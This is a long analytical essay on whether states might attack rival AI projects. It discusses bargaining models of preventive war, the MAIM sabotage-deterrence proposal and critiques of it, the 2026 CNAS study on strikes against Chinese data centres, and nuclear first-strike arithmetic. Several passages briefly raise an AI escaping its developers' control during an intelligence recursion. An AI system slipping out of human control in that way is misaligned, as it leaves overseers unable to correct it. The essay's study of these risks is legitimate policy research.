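The two RAND studies seem to disagree about repeated play. Root finds that it makes the race less stable, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. The difference may come from the moves available, since sabotage in Root's game can hurt a cooperative rival in every round. Root does find that cooperation is possible once the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous technology are added. A large enough shared danger also makes cooperation possible in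 Abraham and colleagues' game, by turning the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust.

### Why the pressure could come years earlier

A technology that would let its owner disarm every rival creates a reason for war once it exists. A state that expects its rival to get the technology first can foresee this, and may conclude that it should fight before the technology exists, while it still has a chance.

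A similar effect occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. By this logic, a known finishing date could start the race immediately.

A trailing power would not necessarily start the war immediately. In the yearly bargaining model, both states foresaw the war, but neither gained by starting it early. A trailing power that keeps its territory, trade and nuclear deterrent during an AI race is probably getting enough from peace to wait, unless waiting makes its attack less likely to succeed.

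Bombing a data centre destroys computing power that a rival is already using, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would only stop new chips from leaving the island. The blockade would therefore take years to have its full effect. Suppose American computing power would otherwise double every year and a blockade stops all growth. If the blockade begins one year before the decisive date, the United States will have half the computing power it would otherwise have had by then, and if it begins three years before, an eighth.

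A Chinese government that believed AI 2027 when it came out would have had an argument for blockading Taiwan at once. In the story, American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power by August 2027, and China has 10 per cent. China's own chips are about three years behind, so a blockade, which would not require an invasion, might be the only quick way to narrow the gap. When China's hawks press their case again in August 2027, it is probably too late, because the chips already in American data centres are enough to produce an AI better than any human researcher the following month.

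The argument for an early blockade rests on three questionable assumptions: that China could avoid a wider war with the United States, that American factories could not replace Taiwan's, and that advanced AI would arrive before China's own chip industry caught up. If AI took ten years longer, China would have risked a great deal to offset a disadvantage in chips that its own industry might have overcome by then.

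In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. Because states in that period do not know what their rivals can do or intend, they may assume the worst and find it rational to strike sooner rather than risk falling behind. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises partly because they were so uncertain about each other.

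The states Kreps describes may attack because they misunderstand the race, rather than because they can see they are losing it. Her example is evidence of restraint as well as danger, since the two superpowers did not go to war in those years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) combines the two fears, warning that a race could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it was moving against them.

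Kreps thinks faster progress could be safer if governments can observe it, for example through published test results and measurements of computing power. She assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long time for mistakes. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. He thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

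If Brundage's date were right, the murky period would be so short that the early and late dangers would almost coincide. Kreps's remedy also depends on rivals letting each other see their progress. A fast, secret race would shorten the murky period but give the trailing state less time to correct a mistaken fear.

### Reasons for a trailing state to wait

A state would need to be confident in a forecast to justify attacking early, and there is little evidence to support such confidence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to start a war over, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is a recognisable step towards a bomb, but a model that does AI research twice as well as the last one might lead to superintelligence, or its successors might soon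 stop improving.

Even detailed forecasts are very uncertain about timing. In AI 2027, AI advances in one year from doing most of an OpenBrain engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. That range would be of little use to a government trying to work out its last safe date for an attack. In the earlier strike-or-wait example, the government did better to wait for proof when the threat was probably imaginary.

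In Debs and Monteiro's model, weak evidence can itself lead to an attack. But the model assumes that the attack would end the threat with acceptable losses. Attacking the United States or China over a vague suspicion would be far more dangerous, so uncertainty seems more likely to delay a war between them than to start one.

Leaders may also not believe the forecasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes sharp disagreement over what AI will do and only the first signs of interest from the superpowers' governments. Some governments may come to treat the race as one they must win, while others see AI mainly as a source of growth. In AI 2027, officials still find superintelligence hard to take seriously as late as August 2027, even after private briefings, partly because it sounds like science fiction.

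Disbelief would also tend to delay any war, even if no one had foreseen the shift and chosen to wait. A government that dismissed the forecasts would do nothing for years, then might become convinced within a few months after seeing a striking demonstration or a stolen document. By then it would have had no chance to prepare an attack carefully and would have little time to negotiate. It might also be convinced of something false. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the essay collection that decisions will depend on what leaders believe AI can do, so fear of an impossible weapon could still lead to a preventive attack.

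A state that waits keeps other choices, too. It can steal its rival's research, improve its own chips, build defences or offer a deal, and the race may turn out to matter less than anyone feared. An early war would put most of that at risk. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States take a similar approach by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and keep long-term options open, not to win the race. A trailing state could apply the same reasoning, and would have less need to attack if it were more confident of surviving second place.

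Waiting has this advantage only while the alternatives remain available. Chinese leaders, for instance, might be content to wait while they could still steal American models, but feel trapped once better security made theft harder. New export controls or a sudden loss of access to a rival's work could therefore create a crisis long before anyone had superintelligence. The most likely early response still seems to be something short of war, because a state would need far more confidence in a forecast to justify attacking a nuclear power than to justify spying or building its own chip factories.

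### A Taiwan war that AI did not cause

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has refused for decades to rule out taking it by force. A war could begin over a move towards formal independence, a collision at sea or a Chinese leader's wish to settle the matter in his lifetime. Taiwan makes so many of the most advanced chips that the war would disrupt AI development, even if nobody in Beijing or Washington had considered that when it started.

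The models in this section leave out the risk of war for reasons unrelated to AI, which could add up over a long race. If the chance of such a war over Taiwan were 2 per cent each year, the chance of one within ten years would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. This risk would be greater in a slow race than in a fast one, whether the slower pace raised or lowered the incentive for a preventive attack.

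AI might also make such a war more likely without being its main cause, as Fearon expected of power shifts in general. Chinese leaders who worried about American AI might be less willing to back down in a dispute over Taiwan, and American leaders who depended on Taiwan's chips might be more willing to defend it. Historians would then struggle to separate the motives, as they have with Germany's in 1914.

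## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival's AI projects

The scenarios and games explore whether a state losing an AI race would attack the winner's project. Some American writers have also considered whether governments should openly threaten such attacks, hoping that the threat would make the worst of them unnecessary. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed response to the danger of conflict over superintelligence.

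### What MAIM proposes

The case for MAIM starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Its AI systems could design new weapons faster than any rival could copy or counter them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but think the speed of invention would matter more than any particular weapon. In the worst case, the state with superintelligence could make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The same commitment problem arises here as in the bargaining models. An American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia, because Russia could do nothing if the United States later broke it.

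Even a well-meaning state leading in AI could endanger everyone by losing control of its AI, so its allies would also have reason to worry. This fear does not depend on a shift in power. Because the leading state would be in danger too, other states might persuade it to stop without threatening it.

Both fears are greatest during what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do all AI research. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The companies' plans are weak evidence that a recursion would work, but a government worried about its survival might not want to assume it would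 fail.

Under MAIM, rivals would respond to such a project in steps. They would begin with espionage to learn how far the work has got, then use covert sabotage to slow or spoil it. They would next launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, with physical strikes on the data centres as a last resort. A state that has seen its project fail once may prefer to negotiate, which would make the later steps unnecessary.

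To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that governments tell one another which activities would provoke which response, and keep discussing these "redlines" as the technology changes. They say governments should threaten only projects that could upset the balance of power, and leave ordinary commercial AI alone. Governments should build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Over time, they should let others verify what they are doing, for example by tracking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

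In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes MAIM as a description of how states will behave from MAIM as a policy they should adopt. The 2025 paper argues for both. A government could accept the description and reject the policy, because a country that expects sabotage may prefer better defences to a shared system of threats.

The description is also open to doubt. Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, question whether governments have the foresight to consider drastic measures against a rival in the race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This answer is convincing for the lower steps of the ladder but less so for bombing a data centre. A head of government would have to order that, and American presidents turned down proposals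 to attack both the Soviet and the Chinese nuclear programmes.

### Acting before the danger exists

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
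| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the system exists |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or slows the project |
| What the threat depends on | Weapons that survive the first attack | Projects that rivals can find and damage |

A large nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and the threat of retaliation can deter one if it is frightening enough beforehand, even if retaliating would not undo the damage. A state that follows Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead acts before it has been harmed, and it has to find its rival's AI project in time and do enough damage to it.

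The MAIM threat may in one respect be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage benefits the saboteur if it works. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not save anyone, so strategists have long wondered whether leaders would do it. But the benefit of sabotage also makes restraint harder to trust, since a state might sabotage a rival that was keeping to the rules, just to be safe.

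Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, had objected that sabotage would be less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that the victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of losing a project can deter a government even if it never finds out who would sabotage it.

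Hendrycks and Khoja call this "AI preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions used here, both are prevention, and the 2025 paper itself describes the sabotage as preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Current law seems to favour the critics, because an unfinished AI project is not an armed attack and would rarely leave, in Webster's words, "no moment for deliberation". Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, much as nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, came to seem normal.

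The comparison with Iran looks worse for MAIM now than it did in September 2025. After the strikes that June, inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium and the attackers went to war again. MAIM relies on rivals being able to see each other's projects, and an attack is likely to end whatever access they had.

### Where to draw the line

Several critics argue that MAIM cannot work because nobody has defined what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal names a redline, the intelligence recursion. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation on their own.

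That extreme case is easy to recognise in theory, but in practice a company might hand over its research to AI gradually, first the programming, then the experiments, then the choice of what to study. No single step would seem serious enough to risk a crisis between nuclear powers, so rivals might tolerate each one and find at the end that people were no longer doing the research.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws similarly rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague a term, and want governments to keep clarifying what they would not accept.

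The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Everyone would notice if it failed, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With AI, rivals might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. There may also be other reasons nobody has attacked the grid, such as that most governments have had little to gain from attacking it.

A red line can also come too late for rivals to act once it is crossed. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Suppose a government needs three weeks to notice a recursion and five more to decide on a response and carry it out. It could stop a recursion that takes six months but not one that takes six weeks.

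If a recursion would move too fast for states to respond in time, Hendrycks and Khoja would use verification to enforce earlier redlines with a wider margin. An earlier redline leaves more time, but it also prohibits more projects that would never have become dangerous and requires every country to give up more useful research. Governments would therefore be less willing to agree to it or to start a conflict over a breach.

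### Seeing what a rival is doing

A redline is useful only if other states can tell when someone has crossed it, but an AI system can improve a great deal inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside. Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, notes that a sudden jump in capability could take states by surprise.

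A state that attacks whenever its intelligence service raises an alarm might often attack by mistake. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a rival has begun a recursion, and that the service would raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if it had and 0.1 if it had not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47, so more than half of the attacks made on such a warning would hit a project that had not begun a recursion. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 0.02, the chance that an alarm is correct rises to about 0.82.

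People with direct access to the models also have trouble judging their capabilities. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a system can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. It gave its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models at the time, only as "at least 16 hours".

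A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than this. It could count chips or measure a site's electricity use, which would show a project's size but not what its models could do. It might steal a company's own test results, but those could have the same weakness as METR's.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear hidden progress even if nobody had proposed deterrence, and that inspections would reduce that fear. This reply is fair but incomplete, because MAIM requires states to act on what they believe about a rival's progress, and so needs better information than a policy of building defences or catching up.

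They also call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", which lets capable foreign states see much of the laboratories' work. That is almost an advantage for MAIM, but the same weakness lets rivals steal the models, so governments and companies have good reasons to fix it. If they do so before inspections begin, rivals will know less about each other just as the systems become more dangerous.

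### Dispersed and hardened targets

A state that expects sabotage can spread its computing over many sites, guard it better or put some of it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of equipment and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. The supply of the best AI hardware is also fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could interrupt it for months or years. A country that diverted money and time into protection would fall behind in the AI race.

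Dispersal could still make a project much more likely to survive. Suppose an attack on one site has a 0.8 chance of disabling it. A project at a single site then has a 0.2 chance of surviving. If the project is spread over five sites and could continue, more slowly, at any one of them, the attacker has to disable all five. If the results at each site are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which leaves the project a 0.67 chance of surviving. Working across several sites would slow the project, and losing all but one would probably slow it further, so the benefit depends on how well AI research can manage with less computing power.

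MAIM would discourage states from hardening their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its project, rejects talks and ignores lesser sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider what to do next. Hardening could therefore make a war start earlier, as moving a weapon programme under a mountain did in the yearly bargaining model.

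Hardening data centres is, on its own, weak evidence of bad intentions. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a state is bidding for dominance. Suppose also that nine in ten such states would fortify their data centres, but that six in ten other states would do the same to keep out thieves, terrorists and foreign spies. Seeing the fortifications should then raise the estimate only from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. Refusing all inspections would be stronger evidence. Frelinger and Mueller, who want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, recommend much of what a nervous rival might see as hardening.

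### Sabotage that only delays the project

An attack on a data centre destroys equipment, but a determined state could start again, because the people who know how to build the AI survive and copies of their models may be stored elsewhere. Rehman and his colleagues add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Abecassis also thinks sabotage would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to stop it.

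Suppose a state that bids for superintelligence loses 20 whether or not the bid succeeds, and gains 100 if it does. Holding back is worth 0. If s is the chance that rivals stop the bid, the expected payoff from trying is 100(1 − s) − 20. The state goes ahead unless s is above 0.8. The table shows how the threshold changes with the losses.

| Case | Chance of sabotage needed to deter the bid |
|---|---|
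| The bid costs 20 | Above 0.8 |
| The bid costs 40 | Above 0.6 |
| The bid costs 20, and sabotage brings further losses of 60 | Above 0.5 |

In the situation Rehman and his colleagues describe, the state loses nothing extra by trying, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Rivals could change that by adding a punishment, such as sanctions, but the policy would then look more like retaliation, which MAIM is supposed to work without.

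Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a bid. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. The higher cost makes the state easier to deter, as in the second row of the table. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If spending another 20 cuts the chance of sabotage from 0.7 to 0.5, the state expects a payoff of 10 with or without the protection. If the protection works any better than that, it makes the bid more attractive.

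The proposals are also meant to steer states away from the most dangerous methods. If rivals threaten to sabotage a recursion but leave slower research alone, a government may choose the slower route. That seems more achievable than ending a rival's programme, since the rival would have to give up less.

Delay also matters in itself, because MAIM is meant to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. If a project needs two more years of work and a yearly act of sabotage destroys six months' progress, it would take three and a half years to finish. Whether the extra eighteen months help depends on how governments use them. They could negotiate inspections, or the target could use the time to move its work out of reach, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

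### Escalation between nuclear powers

Even limited sabotage could lead to a larger war. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply might also cut power to homes and hospitals, or look like the start of a wider attack. A government that had lost its most important AI project might feel it had to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that this danger comes from superintelligence itself. Without cooperation, they argue, rational states would find that "escalation is unavoidable", so agreed steps and regular talks are better than a panic. The superpowers' record with nuclear weapons suggests that "unavoidable" is too strong. The United States let China build a bomb in 1964 without any such steps or talks in place, partly because officials decided that they could tolerate it. Superintelligence might be far more threatening, but leaders would have to believe that before they acted.

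Early sabotage on the ladder may also fail as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to signal that a state has crossed a line and that worse may follow. They also say MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, but an attack cannot send that signal if the victim has no idea who was behind it. Sabotage that looks like an accident slows the project without warning anybody. For sabotage to work as a warning, the victim has to recognise it as sabotage and guess who did it and why, which also makes retaliation more likely.

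Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney also sees a stronger motive for Russia, because it has little AI development of its own for others to threaten and so the arrangement would not really be mutual. An agreement between the United States and China to limit their projects might reassure Russia, but Russia could also object to both of them moving ahead together.

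### The CNAS study of August 2026

Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to restrain every country, including their own. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) focuses on what the United States should do about China. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published it on 27 August. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will come, and asks what the two countries would do.

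One of the study's nine recommendations is that officials hold a "scenario exercise" on "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". The executive summary, which includes this recommendation, does not mention military strikes. The body of the study includes them among the options open to the state that is behind. That state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He says the final option, attacking with missiles and bombs, would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

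Stokes divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. According to the South China Morning Post, he discusses strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has developed it. A strike on a working Chinese AGI would fall in the third phase, while a preventive strike would come earlier, most plausibly in the second. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. A government could then find it hard to tell whether it was preventing a Chinese AGI or attacking one that already existed.

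His other cautions weaken the case for a strike. He writes that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. The United States would have to work out which sites to hit and with what, and weigh the risk of a general war. The study also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If that is right, the United States could lose the race to AGI and still have time to respond.

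CNAS also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China about AI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Falling behind would give the United States much less reason to resort to bombing if it could probably steal the technology. But Stokes notes that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to gather technological secrets.

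At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this with how earlier policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and used the science to develop policy. Such planning does not necessarily lead to an attack. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs' plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear plants showed how large the operation would have to be. Similar planning for AI might be equally discouraging, though Chinese officials who heard about it could easily see it as preparation for an attack.

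### How the study was reported, and the reaction from China

The press coverage concentrated on the strikes. The headline in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is fairly accurate, since Stokes did want officials to consider them, but it leaves out the less drastic options. Other summaries dropped the word "consider". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes strikes as a proposal, though Stokes called them the most dangerous option. TechRadar wrote that the study suggests AGI is inevitable, but CNAS only assumes this for the sake of argument and thinks AGI might never become China's main goal in AI.

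William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to strike Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies to the evidence for an attack as well as its consequences, because a preventive strike punishes a state for a use of AI that has not happened.

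*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could treat each other's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids as a "strategic threat". It also accused the study of floating a "preemptive strike", although an attack on an unfinished AGI would be preventive. The commentary expressed concern about CNAS's closeness to the American government, since CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. A commentary on a Chinese-language news site in Canada was also hostile, but pointed out that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government.

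A newspaper commentary is not a Chinese government statement either, and neither article describes how China would respond to a strike. Global Times says only that China will not let the "fantasy" succeed. The reaction still shows one difficulty with MAIM. Its supporters want rivals to discuss redlines calmly and in public, but Global Times saw the first well-publicised American discussion of striking Chinese data centres as a plan for aggression.

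### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, before the CNAS study came out, Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. The strikes made it harder to dismiss the idea of data centres as military targets. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and Iran could reach these even though it was much weaker than its enemies.

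TechRadar says the strikes knocked American military capabilities offline, and cites them as evidence that bombing is fairly effective at neutralising AI systems. But interrupting a service is much easier than stopping the development of a new model. Amazon's centres in the Gulf rent out computing power to many customers, who can often move their work to another region. To stop a rival's AGI, a country would have to disable enough of the rival's computing power to halt the research, and keep it disabled while the rival rebuilt. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to do this.

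The strikes are also weak evidence about escalation between great powers, because the American response to a strike in Bahrain is a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond to one at home. Iran was already at war, so hitting a data centre did not start one, and the data centres it hit were in countries without nuclear weapons. China's data centres are mostly on its own territory, behind much stronger air defences, and bombing them would mean attacking a nuclear power's homeland.

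However, the attacks may have made fortified data centres harder to interpret, because any company building in a region at risk of war now has a reason to protect its sites against missiles and drones, whatever it plans to use the computers for.

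## Whether a nuclear power would attack over AI

Researchers disagree about how likely a nuclear power is to attack another's AI projects, largely because they disagree about what superintelligence could do to a country that still has nuclear weapons.

### What the decision depends on

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash consider what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, without assessing whether AGI is technically within reach. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*,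 place this assessment at the low end of the published range and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

Judging by the bargaining models, a state would have to weigh how much power AGI would shift and how fast, how long the first state to build it would stay ahead, whether an attack would work, how much harm the attacker would suffer, and what the alternatives are. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a rival's permanent dominance would be a loss of 100 for the trailing state and has a 0.5 chance of happening if nobody interferes. An attack that works with probability 0.4 then averts an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. The attack itself brings a loss of 5 and a 0.2 chance of a nuclear war that would add a loss of 200, so the expected loss from attacking is 5 + 0.2 × 200 = 45, more than the 20 it averts.

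| Case | Expected loss averted | Expected cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 20 | 45 |
| The rival's dominance would last only five years | 8 | 45 |
| Leaders are certain the rival will dominate them | 40 | 45 |
| They are certain, and the attack works with probability 0.8 | 80 | 45 |
| As in the row above, but theft has a 0.5 chance of closing the gap | 40 | 45 |
| Numbers as above, but the chance of nuclear war is 0.05 | 20 | 15 |

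The shift in power may be slow enough for the two states to adjust peacefully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) cites sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Others it cites think espionage would soon erase any lead. The second row shows how much a short lead would weaken the case for war, using the same discount for later years as the earlier example of a Chinese bomb.

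In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a conventional attack would probably fail, and an attack big enough to succeed would start the nuclear war the attacker most wants to avoid.

In the table, the trailing state attacks only in the fourth and last rows. In the fourth, its leaders are sure that they face domination, fairly sure that bombing would prevent it, and have no better option. Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which fits Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. In the last row, leaders hold much more ordinary beliefs about AI but expect little retaliation. Covert sabotage might fit this case, so it seems a likelier first step than bombing. Sabotage would also be dangerous if leaders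 misjudged the victim's response.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The leading state would then be the attacker, and the war would come after the first AGI is built rather than just before. This is closer to Copeland's theory, in which a leading state attacks because it expects to decline, than to the scenarios in which a trailing China strikes American data centres.

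One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and doesn't have to rely on a forecast. AGI might also help it find the rival's sites or defend itself against retaliation. Suppose these advantages raise the chance of success in the example to 0.7 and halve the chance of nuclear war to 0.1. An attack then averts an expected loss of 35 and causes an expected loss of 25, so it is worth making.

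But the leader would also have less to fear from losing its monopoly, since a rival that caught up would be the leader's equal and might never dominate it. If losing the monopoly would do the leader 60 units of harm instead of 100, an attack would avert only 21 of them, and the leader would do better to accept a second AGI. The United States accepted a second nuclear power after 1949, although its monopoly had been too weak to make a quick victory likely. An AGI monopoly might be much stronger, or rivals might steal the technology before its owner could turn it into weapons.

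### Delaney's case that war is a serious risk

Delaney thinks that a state which develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might do so by outgrowing the rest of the world, by inventing new weapons or by undermining other countries' second-strike capability. Treaties normally hold partly because a state that breaks one loses trade and military cooperation. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore those losses, so its earlier promises would not bind it.

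Other countries would therefore depend on the winner's goodwill. Delaney stresses that they might not object to a rival's superintelligence in itself. They would much prefer it to risking a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone. Because the rival cannot guarantee this, they may have a self-interested reason to attack first.

Private information makes the problem worse, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what its models can do, and will know even less once companies keep their best models for internal use. Delaney thinks spies inside the leading project could provide much of the missing information.

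His argument explains why countries might reject a peaceful deal, but that alone doesn't make war worthwhile. In the first row of the table, the trailing state faces a 0.5 chance of permanent domination and no promise can protect it, yet it does better not to attack because a nuclear war could do it so much damage.

The probability of a decisive advantage is also in dispute. One reader replied to Delaney that he had looked into the question and put the probability below 10 per cent, because reliably undermining a second-strike capability would be so hard. At 10 per cent, the attack in the first row averts an expected loss of 4 instead of 20. Both probability estimates rest mostly on judgement, but the gap between them explains much of the disagreement about war.

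### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

Delaney built his argument on James Fearon's 1995 theory of war, but Fearon is much less worried about AGI. In his 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against its missiles. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep critical systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker could never test the whole operation in advance.

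Suppose the defender has 200 nuclear missiles on separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have even odds of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.7 per cent chance against each launcher.

An attacker does better by combining attack and defence. If it can also shoot down nine in ten of the surviving missiles, each launcher has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a warhead through, and the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of not being hit at all. A leader would still have to accept an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city, and nobody could check these figures without starting the war. A single failure could also change the result either way. A cyberattack on the defender's command system might disable every launcher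 at once, while a hidden flaw in the attacker's plan might leave most of them working.

If Fearon is right, even a country with an overwhelming economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear rival. The trailing state would then be free of its worst fear, invasion, and would have much less reason to attack. It would still have some motive, because a state may fight to avoid a worse peace even when it doesn't fear invasion, as Fearon's own explanation of the 1991 Gulf War shows. China, for example, could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose markets, allies and its hopes of taking Taiwan. These losses would be serious, but its leaders would find it harder to justify risking nuclear war to prevent them than to prevent an invasion.

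Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AGI would help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and to turn societies against themselves. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to reduce that danger if the technology had already spread. The threat might instead give the great powers a reason to cooperate.

### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders could still fear a disarming strike. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors note his argument but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. A state that launched its missiles because it expected to lose them within hours would be acting preemptively, even if the AI race had created its fear of a first strike years earlier.

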